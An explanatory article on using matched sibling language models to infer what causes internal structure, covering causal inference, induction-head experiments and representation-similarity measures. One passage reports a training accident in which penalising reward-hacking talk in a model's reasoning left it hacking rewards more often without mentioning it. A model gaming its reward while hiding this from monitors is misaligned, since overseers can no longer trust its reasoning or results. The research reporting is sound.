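# Matched sibling models as evidence about what causes a model's internal structure

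## What are matched sibling models, and why compare them?

Matched sibling models are two or more neural networks built to be the same except for one design choice. That choice might be the training data, how the software splits up text, a mathematical function inside the network, a late stage of training, or how long training ran. Most of these networks are language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers compare the insides of the siblings as well as their answers to learn how the choice affects the structure that forms during training.

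A model's internal structure needs explaining because nobody designs it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers have found a good deal of structure inside trained models and hold many opinions about why it is there, but testing those opinions usually takes more than one model.

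### How a language model is built

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. One tokenizer might keep "unhappiness" whole, while another might split it into three tokens. The network receives only these tokens, not the letters in them.

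The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

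h (next layer) = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the parts before that point. Because it is a sum, researchers can split a computation into contributions from separate parts, which makes transformers easier to study. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

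Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mix of information from those positions. When the model predicts "are" over "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", a head might put most of its weight on "keys".

The feed-forward block works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

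FeedForward(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the matrices, b₁ and b₂ are added constants, and σ is the activation function. The outputs of σ are the block's neurons. The original transformer's activation function was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Many later models, including Meta's Llama 3, use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which the block computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them entry by entry.

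The activation function affects what a researcher can sensibly study. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons a more natural unit of study than single entries of the residual stream. An engineer could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, and the model would compute the same thing. This doesn't work for the neurons, because the activation function would then act on different quantities.

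### How it is trained

The entries of these matrices are the model's weights. There are often billions of them, and they start out random. In pretraining, a program feeds the model text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over up to trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

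Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It consists of supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, preference training on judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Throughout training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

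Training involves a few random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two complete training runs with the same code and data but different seeds produce models with different weights and, to some extent, different internal structure. Anyone comparing siblings has to judge the differences between them against this run-to-run variation.

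### What "internals" means

A model's internals include its weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information, such as the language of the text or whether a noun is plural.

Neurons are the obvious unit to examine, and sometimes they reward it. Often, though, one neuron responds strongly to several things that have nothing to do with each other, so researchers have turned to features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of some concept and also has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. In practice the structure is usually a direction. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that they can add or remove to make a model refuse requests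 or stop refusing them. (It may not be the only way the model encodes refusal.)

A circuit is a set of parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. The standard example is induction heads, which are attention heads that work together to continue a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace".

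This research very often uses two tools, probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model does. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, inserts it into a run on another input, and checks how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If inserting one activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris", that activation affects which city the model names.

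### Two kinds of causal claim

Patching gives evidence that a particular component of a model causes a particular output. It requires only one model, because the intervention is made inside a model that has already been trained.

Patching can't show that a design choice, such as using ReLU, training on code, or adding a round of reinforcement learning, caused a model to develop some internal structure in the first place. Suppose a team finds a neuron in a ReLU model that responds only to French text, and confirms that switching it off makes the model's French worse. The team now knows what the neuron does, but not whether the model would have had such a neuron with a different activation function. To find out, the team needs another model that differs in the activation function and as little else as possible.

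People often make claims about the effects of design choices, sometimes implicitly. One example concerns superposition, the hypothesis that models pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, which would help explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a consequence of what the architecture permits rather than as inevitable, and several groups are building architectures meant to discourage it. Comparing matched siblings can help test whether such an architecture makes a model's internals easier to interpret, and whether the design change its designers had in mind is the reason.

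Design choices might also matter rather little. One hypothesis in the field is that models trained independently on similar tasks converge on similar internals. The survey separates a weak version, in which the same kinds of computation recur across models, from a strong one, in which the representations themselves approach a common form. The weak version has decent support from recurring attention patterns, features and circuits. The strong version rests mostly on numerical measures of similarity between models, and recent studies have found those results fragile. This matters a lot for using interpretability in safety work. If the strong version is right, a method for detecting deception in one model has a fair chance of working in the next. If it is wrong, changing the tokenizer or training data could break the method.

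### Natural experiments

Researchers can rarely afford to train large models just to compare them, so they often compare existing ones instead. Other sciences have long used a similar approach, called a natural experiment. The classic example is the physician John Snow's study of cholera in London.

In the early 1850s two private companies sold Thames water in south London, and over a large area their pipes ran down the same streets. At first, both drew their water from stretches of the river polluted by sewage. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its works upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the city's sewers, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company stayed at Battersea. Neighbours, rich and poor alike, now drank different water, mostly because an owner or occupier had chosen one company or the other years before, when neither supply was clean. John Snow, who believed that cholera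 spread through contaminated water, saw that this amounted to an experiment on some 300,000 people.

When cholera came back in 1854, John Snow went from house to house to find out which company supplied water to each home where someone had died. Residents often didn't know, so he tested the water for salt, which was about forty times as concentrated in the Southwark and Vauxhall Company's water as in the Lambeth Company's. In the first seven weeks he counted 1,263 deaths in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, or 315 for every 10,000 houses. Houses supplied by Lambeth had 98 deaths, or 37 for every 10,000.

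Snow's comparison was not perfectly matched. He had only a total number of houses for each company, with no breakdown by district, so he could not limit his death rates to the streets where the pipes ran side by side. In his table, 738 of the 1,263 deaths were in sub-districts that the Lambeth Company did not serve. Those sub-districts could have differed from the rest in crowding or in nearness to the river. Snow's conclusion was right, and the gap in death rates is too large for such differences to explain. But either one would be a hidden difference, meaning anything besides the named cause that differs between the groups and could explain the result.

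Social scientists disagree about what counts as a natural experiment. Titiunik (2021), in *Natural Experiments*, describes one usage that requires a real lottery run by someone other than the researcher. For example, after Texas redrew its senate districts, senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide who would serve two years and who four. A looser usage covers cases like Snow's, in which an outside event sorts people in a way that resembles a lottery. Under Titiunik's own definition, the researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment, does not know the rule behind it, and can point to an external factor that makes the assignment probabilistic. Titiunik also argues that natural experiments differ in kind from randomised ones, so a researcher cannot treat them as slightly worse randomised experiments.

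### Found pairs and purpose-trained pairs

Found pairs, siblings that exist for reasons unrelated to the study, can be called natural experiments in the looser sense of the term. An example is a base model and its chat version, both published by the same company. Many found pairs would fail the third condition of Titiunik's definition, because developers have reasons for choosing a tokenizer or a dataset, and those reasons tend to lead them to make other changes too.

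Some found comparisons use models that are only loosely siblings. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tests whether a model's familiarity with a sentence reflects how often the sentence appeared in its training data. The study runs the same sentence through one model from each of two public families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and compares the difference in their prediction error with the difference in how many times the sentence appeared in their training data. Using the same sentence for both models removes much of the effect of its length, topic and fluency, but it doesn't correct for the families' different tokenizers, as the paper acknowledges.

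Found pairs can also come about by mistake. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces on the way to its answer. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. During the training run, which was small and not part of any product, open discussion of reward hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of reward hacking that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

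Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and there talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in talk, as Google concluded. The evidence that it caused the rise in silent shortcuts is weaker, because those two percentages come from the beginning and end of a single run, and a model changes in many ways during training. All of these figures describe written reasoning, which is output, rather than activations. To learn about internals from the accident, someone would need checkpoints from both runs. They could then train a probe to detect shortcut-taking and test whether the activations still carry the information after it has disappeared from the text.

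A purpose-trained pair is one that researchers train to test the effect of a choice, which makes it an ordinary experiment rather than a natural one. Titiunik points out that an experiment need not involve random assignment, and that physicists and chemists often do without it because they know enough to control the conditions directly. Researchers who train their own models have similar control, since they can give both models the same data in the same order and change one line of code.

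Each condition in a matched sibling experiment is called an arm. Because training is expensive, many studies have only one training run per arm. A difference between the two models could then come from the design choice or from the random seed, and one pair isn't enough to tell which.

*Double Trouble* (2026) compares English-only models with models also trained on one of eight other languages, to test whether the second language changes how a model represents English. A difference might arise because a bilingual model has seen less English or because it has trained for longer, so the study compares the models once with the same number of English training steps and once with the same total number of steps. It also includes English-only models that differ only in their seeds, to show how much models differ by chance. For all eight languages, the gap between bilingual and English-only models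 was larger than the average gap between seeds. The gap remained when both models had trained on the same English documents, although the margin of error was wide for some languages.

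## What can a difference between two siblings prove?

Suppose a team trains two language models that differ only in their activation function. The ReLU model has 30 neurons that respond only to French text, and its SwiGLU sibling has 12. The team wants to conclude that ReLU caused the extra French neurons. Using causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, the team can define that claim and determine when the comparison supports it.

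### The effect of a design choice

Let d be the design choice, with d = 1 for ReLU and d = 0 for SwiGLU, and let s be the seed. Z(d, s) is whatever the team measures inside the finished model, in this case the number of French neurons. The effect of the choice is the average difference across seeds:

Effect = average over s of [Z(1, s) − Z(0, s)]

One pair supplies only one of the differences in this average. Say the team trains two more pairs and counts 18 French neurons against 20, then 24 against 19. The differences are now 18, −2 and 5, so the estimated effect is 7, much less than the 18 from the original pair. How many seeds a team needs depends on how much its measurement varies from run to run.

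AI researchers can train a model twice from the same seed, once with each design. This gives them an advantage over medical researchers, who can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The same seed doesn't guarantee the same starting weights, because initializing extra matrices can change which random numbers the other matrices get. These differences make the estimate of the design's effect noisier but don't bias it.

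The measured difference equals the effect of the design change only under certain conditions, most obviously that nothing else changes along with the design. If the SwiGLU model also had a lower learning rate, the team has measured the effect of both changes together. Sometimes one change forces another. For example, a SwiGLU block has three matrices where a ReLU block has two, so an engineer must either accept more weights or make the block narrower.

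The treatment also has to be well defined. "Training on code" could mean 5% Python at the start of training or 40% mixed code at the end, and these might have different effects on a model's internals. The siblings must not influence each other either. If a developer trains one model on text that its sibling wrote, that model's internals depend partly on the sibling's design.

Finally, the measurement has to mean the same thing in both models. ReLU and SwiGLU neurons compute their outputs differently, so counting a neuron as "responding" when its output exceeds 0.5 may be a stricter test in one model than in the other.

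### Finding a property and enforcing it

A team can select two public models that already differ in some property, such as the amount of code in their training data, or it can enforce that difference by training its own pair. The two approaches can give opposite answers.

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial languages. A probabilistic finite automaton generates each language. This simple machine moves at random between a fixed set of states, according to set probabilities, and outputs a symbol with each move. Because the researchers know those probabilities, they know exactly what a model trained on the output ought to learn.

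They wanted to know how a model's performance on a symbol depends on how often the symbol appears in the training data. Their causal graph has four parts, the automaton A, the dataset D, the learned model L and its performance M:

A → D → L → M, and also A → M

The extra arrow from A to M is there because the researchers score the model against the automaton, and some automata are harder to learn than others. So the automaton affects both how often a symbol appears and how well the model does.

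Now take a property of the dataset, such as "contains this symbol exactly 100 times". One way to study it is to generate many datasets in the ordinary way and look at those that happen to have the property. Statisticians call this conditioning. The alternative is to change the sampling procedure so that every automaton produces a dataset with the property, which they write with the word "do". Simplified to a finite set of automata a, the expected performance in each case is:

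E[M | property] = Σ E[M | a, property] × P(a | property)

E[M | do(property)] = Σ E[M | a, property] × P(a)

Only the weights at the end differ. Conditioning on the property gives more weight to automata that tend to produce it on their own, while enforcing the property leaves the mix of automata unchanged.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues sampled 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. When they controlled how many times a symbol appeared, the models' errors on it fell as it became more common. When they let the counts occur naturally, errors rose until the symbol had appeared about 250 times, then fell. The automata that naturally produced few examples of a symbol were easier to learn. Anyone who looked only at the natural datasets would have concluded that, up to a point, more examples make a symbol harder to learn.

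This study measured predictions rather than internals, but the same graph applies if M is a count of neurons or a probe's accuracy. For found pairs, the developer takes the automaton's place in the graph. If developers who use a lot of code also tend to train for longer, comparing their models with others mixes the effect of code with the effect of longer training.

### When a structure is a by-product

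Even a perfectly matched pair can't show whether a change in a model's internal structure caused a change in its performance. Suppose a new mix of training data raises the number of induction heads in a model from 2 to 6. It also raises accuracy from 40% to 60% on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples. The data caused both changes. It might have improved accuracy by producing more induction heads, which would be a case of mediation, or it might have improved accuracy in some other way and produced the extra heads as a by-product.

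The table gives three made-up rules for how accuracy depends on the data and the heads.

| Rule for accuracy (%) | Old data, 2 heads | New data, 6 heads | New data, heads held at 2 | Share of the gain that runs through the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 5 × heads | 40 | 60 | 40 | All |
| 35 + 2.5 × heads, plus 10 for new data | 40 | 60 | 50 | Half |
| 40, plus 20 for new data | 40 | 60 | 60 | None |

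An ordinary pair of siblings shows only the "old data, 2 heads" and "new data, 6 heads" columns, and neither column changes from one rule to another. To tell the rules apart, researchers also need a model with the new data but still 2 heads.

In symbols, let Y(d, z) be the behaviour of a model with design d and an amount z of the structure, and let Z(d) be the amount that design d naturally produces. The total effect splits into two parts:

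Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)) = [Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0))] + [Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))]

The first bracket after the equals sign is the part that runs through the structure, and the second is the part that doesn't. Both contain Y(1, Z(0)), the behaviour of a model that ordinary training never produces, one with the new design but the old amount of structure.

Statisticians have methods for estimating the split anyway, by studying how structure and behaviour vary together across many cases. For siblings, this would mean training many seeds per arm and checking whether models with more induction heads also do better. The methods assume that nothing else affects both the structure and the behaviour. This is hard to justify because the researcher sets the design but doesn't control the structure that forms during training. If the layers in one run happen to learn to work together early, for example,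 that run might develop more induction heads and also have better few-shot accuracy for reasons unrelated to those heads. As *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) points out, even a randomised experiment can't test the assumption directly.

*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) offers a partial check on whether the whole effect runs through the measured structures and no hidden cause interferes. If both are true, then once we know a model's structures, knowing its design adds nothing to what we can predict about its behaviour. For example, among models with four induction heads, those trained on old and new data should be equally accurate. If they aren't, either the data also affects accuracy by another route or something hidden affects both heads and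 accuracy, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The test also needs far more models than the handful per arm that is feasible in most language model experiments.

The other option is to force the structure to take a particular value, but this has a drawback too. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) describes how, once researchers set the structure themselves, they can no longer see what the design would have done to it. They therefore need ordinary siblings as well as siblings whose structure they have set.

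### Interventions on a finished model

The easiest way to control a structure is to change it after training. For example, a team could switch off four of the six induction heads in the new-data model and see whether accuracy drops back to 40%.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out which claims this type of evidence supports, using a ladder of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, such as a probe's success at predicting refusals from a layer's activations. The middle rung is intervention. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can claim only that effect, and only for the kinds of prompts tested. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a particular harmful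 request would have refused if one activation had been different. Answering that requires assumptions about what else stays fixed.

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should not use evidence from one rung to support a claim on a higher one. For example, activation patching shows that changing a component is enough to change a behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on that component alone, since other parts of the network may be able to produce it too. Calling the component "the mechanism" therefore overstates the evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They judged this largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they accept that some of these may just be the field's conventions.

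Some researchers think this level of rigour is unnecessary, and that interpretability methods should be judged by their results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to the real one only if the test has ruled out other explanations that would also pass it. This seems right for sibling comparisons, whose purpose is to predict how a design choice will affect models that nobody has trained yet.

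*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) uses the human tailbone to explain a further limitation of studying finished models. A structure might form early in training and later become useless, as the tailbone did, while the rest of the network grows around it. Removing it then damages the model, even though the model could have learned the same behaviour without it. Researchers have to intervene during training to find out whether a behaviour needs a structure to develop.

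### Early experiments during training

Much of this work concerns induction heads because Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is the ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of the text. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4, which means the models gave the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short window. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads.

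To go beyond this coincidence in timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An induction head looks for tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token, so it normally needs a head in an earlier layer to record what came before each token. The team made that step unnecessary by changing the keys, the vectors a head uses to decide which tokens to attend to:

new key at position j = g × key(j) + (1 − g) × key(j − 1)

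Each head learns its own g, a number between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

But smeared keys let every head see the previous token, which might help with more than induction. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They also suggested that the sudden change might happen when a model learns to combine its layers, which would produce induction heads and other forms of in-context learning together.

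Chen and colleagues tried blocking a structure. They worked with BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

Loss = prediction error + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages such attention and a negative λ encourages it. They trained three seeds per setting and tested each model on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. After 100,000 steps, ordinary models preferred the grammatical sentence 74% of the time and models with the penalty 67%. Guessing would give 50%. Models rewarded for the structure also scored 74%, but their prediction error was much worse, at 2.39 against 1.77 for ordinary models.

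Chen and colleagues concluded that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is somewhat too strong for a drop of seven points, and they acknowledge that models eventually represent some of what they lost in other ways. The penalty also discourages heads from attending to the words that matter most for grammar, so it could hurt performance directly, whether or not specialised heads are important in themselves. When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner than usual and the models did slightly better than ordinary ones for a while. When they kept it on much longer, the structure never properly formed. Any claim about the effect of suppressing grammatical attention therefore needs to specify when it was suppressed.

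Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, gained finer control through clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. They trained two-layer transformers on an artificial task. Each sequence showed two labeled images of handwritten characters, then another image of one of those characters, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could succeed only by using the context.

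The second layer had eight heads, all of which behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest head from a finished network left accuracy at about 98%, and removing any other made almost no difference. But the strongest head on its own also reached about 98%, so the small effect of removing a head doesn't show that the head did little. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with just one second-layer head switched on, each of the eight learned the task almost perfectly, so the extra heads weren't necessary for learning, though they made it faster.

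Induction heads formed later when the data had more types of character or more labels. The researchers clamped parts of the circuit to trace these effects and found that extra characters made it harder to learn which earlier image to attend to, while extra labels made it harder to learn to copy the answer. This comes closer to showing mediation than most work on language models, although the networks were tiny and the task was far simpler than language.

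### Language models that learn without copying

None of these experiments established whether a language model trained on ordinary text needs induction heads for in-context learning that goes beyond copying. The measure that Olsson and colleagues used combines copying with other in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in models with 1 billion parameters.

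Their method, Hapax, is named after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Whenever two adjacent tokens repeat an earlier pair, training leaves out the model's error on the second token. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, training does not reward the model for predicting "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the objective. The ordinary sibling had the same architecture, data and seed.

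The intervention worked, though not completely. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 attention heads scored above 80% on a standard test for induction heads at some point in training. In the Hapax model, only one did. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than its sibling's. Ignoring so many tokens might have weakened the model in general, so the team also trained a control model that ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this control model copied about as well as the ordinary model (93.5% against 93.7%), while the Hapax model reached only 13.3%.

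Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as giving Egypt's capital after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. The Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. But in some of these tasks, the right answer often happened to appear among the examples. When the researchers excluded such prompts, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model only 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's earlier success had come from copying.

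These results are evidence against the broad version of the 2022 hypothesis. The sudden improvement in the old measure seems to reflect copying. On tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model doesn't improve suddenly, and the two siblings improve by similar amounts.

A result like this is easier to interpret than the one from BERT, because a behaviour that survives can't have depended entirely on the full-strength structure, whereas one that disappears might have been lost to side effects of the intervention. Side effects could still hide a partial contribution from the structure. Hapax shifts training towards tokens that copying can't predict, which might improve the other tasks and so offset some of the harm from losing induction heads. The main comparison also uses only one seed, though two more seeds, run on different hardware and at different numerical precision, showed similar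 trends, as did a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters. Accuracy was low on some tasks, at about 4% to 6% on translation for both models.

### Adding more of a structure

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) controlled the growth of induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters by changing the training weight of certain tokens, mainly those that complete a repeated sequence. They tried weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4, with four seeds each. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three and developed them sooner. A steady response like this across several seeds is good evidence that the data caused the structure.

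The presence of extra induction heads does not show that they are useful. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed copying exercises into ordinary training text, the simplest being 20 random tokens repeated once. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds and the same amount of computation in every arm. At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly more widely. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text had stronger induction heads, and they appeared in earlier layers.

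Performance on standard few-shot benchmarks barely changed at any size. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the next item in a series, the ordinary model clearly did best among the largest models. Sabry and Belz then switched off the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At 1 billion parameters, this lowered the ordinary model's score on the simpler tasks by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model given exercises in repeating sequences. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered the scores by 4.0% and 2.6% respectively. Sabry and Belz infer that the exercises produced heads that look like induction heads but contribute less to performance.

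That may be so, but the figures are noisy. At the smallest size, removing random heads from the ordinary model *raised* its score by 17%. The exercises also replaced natural text, and models trained on them were worse at predicting ordinary language at every size. That loss could have cancelled out a real benefit from extra induction heads.

Another experiment by Wang and Murfet shows how an intervention can succeed for a reason its designers did not intend. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. A model could fit the training data equally well by checking the nesting or by just checking that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. They used test strings such as "))((" to find out which rule each model had learned, with a score near 1 for nesting and near 0 for counting. The average score across 100 models was 0.310.

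The researchers then added strings meant to make the counting rule more complex, meaning that training would have to set the weights more precisely to implement it. Their theory predicts that training favours the less complex of two equally accurate solutions, so more models should learn nesting. The average score rose to 0.497. But when Wang and Murfet measured complexity directly, they found that the new strings had made the nesting rule simpler and had not made the counting rule more complex. Without that measurement, the higher score would have seemed to confirm that the strings had worked as intended.

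## How can the insides of two different models be compared?

Many questions about the insides of two sibling models require knowing which neuron in one corresponds to which in the other. Training doesn't ensure that corresponding neurons have the same number, so neuron 512 might respond to French text in one model and to semicolons in its sibling. Some comparisons don't require matching neurons. For example, a team can count how many neurons in each model respond to French text.

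The numbering of neurons in a feed-forward block is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps two of them, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the model computes exactly the same thing. Training from different starting weights produces different orderings, and it can also produce different axes in the residual stream, where the choice of axes is arbitrary too. Two models could therefore learn identical features and still have weights that look unrelated.

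This problem mostly doesn't arise between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so neuron 512 in the fine-tuned model began as neuron 512 in the base model and tends to keep its role. Researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's, or copy an activation directly from one model into the other. Siblings trained from different starting weights require methods that don't depend on the coordinates.

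### Running the same test on both models

The simplest method is to train a separate probe on each model for the same property, such as whether a noun is plural, and compare the probes' accuracy layer by layer. Each probe learns its own weights, so the two models' neurons don't have to correspond. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, did this with image classifiers of different depths. In the shallower networks, probes for the image's category became more accurate with each layer. In a network eight times as deep as the original, accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point, so the later layers added nothing useful for the task.

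Researchers have to choose which property to probe for in advance, so probes miss any difference that nobody thought to look for. Two models might also represent a property differently even if probes for it are equally accurate on both.

To compare how the models use information, a team could run the same activation patching in both, for example by trying the patch that turns "Rome" into "Paris" at every layer and recording where it works. Both models produce answers in the same form, so the results are comparable even though the activations are not. But the intervention has to be equally strong in both. If one model's activations are generally larger, adding a vector of a fixed length will disturb it less. Siblings may also differ in how many spare components they have, like the extra induction heads in the networks that Singh and colleagues studied. Removing a component might then have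 little effect in one model and a large effect in the other, even if the component normally has the same function in both.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers without requiring a researcher to choose a property in advance. Because the two models' neurons don't correspond, the researcher runs the same inputs through both models and checks whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

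Let X be a table of activations from a layer of the first model, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Y is the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average, Kornblith and colleagues compute:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX has one entry for every pair of neurons, one from each model. Each entry is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of the two neurons' activations. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

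Here is a made-up example with four inputs and two neurons per model.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| cats | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| piano | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| pianos | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

Model A's first neuron separates animals from instruments, and its second, weaker neuron separates singular from plural. Model B has the same neurons in the opposite order. For A and B, the entries of YᵀX are 0, 4, 16 and 0, and their squares add up to 272, which is the top of the fraction. The bottom is also 272, so CKA is 1. Model C makes the same two distinctions, but it separates singular from plural more strongly than animals from instruments. The top of the fraction falls to 8² + 8² = 128, so CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

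CKA doesn't change when the activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, but it does depend on how much they vary along each direction. In real networks, a few directions with a lot of variation can dominate the score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this dependence on purpose. They proved that a measure unaffected by rotation and every kind of stretching can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are test inputs.

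They tested CKA on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the one at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression managed 45.4%, and none of the older measures based on canonical correlation exceeded 15.1%. (On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.)

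A CKA score can still mislead. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compared a set of activations with a copy in which 2% of the data points had been disturbed. As the disturbance grew, CKA fell almost to zero, though the other 98% were identical. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that they could often change the score a great deal with little effect on what the model does. A low CKA between siblings is therefore weak evidence that they work differently unless the researchers have checked for outliers, and even a reliable score wouldn't show what the difference is.

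### Matching neurons and stitching layers

For a more detailed comparison, researchers can try to match each neuron in one model with its counterpart in the other. They record every neuron's activations on the same inputs, compute the correlation between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. In the example above, this would match the neurons of A and C perfectly, because correlation does not depend on the overall strength of a neuron's responses.

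The method assumes that single neurons are the right units to compare. Suppose a model D had model A's activations rotated by 45 degrees. CKA between them would be 1, but the best pairing would match one neuron with a correlation of 0.89 and the other with only 0.45. Real networks seem to have this problem to some extent. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2016) found that image networks did not share the specific axes they learned, and that information was partly in single neurons and partly spread over several. Some types of neuron do recur, such as the curve detectors found in many image models.

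Stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. Researchers run an input through the early layers of model A, convert the result with a learned map, and feed it into the later layers of model B. The map is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applies the method to language models of different sizes from the same family. In that work, training the map to reproduce B's activations was enough, without training it on next-token prediction.

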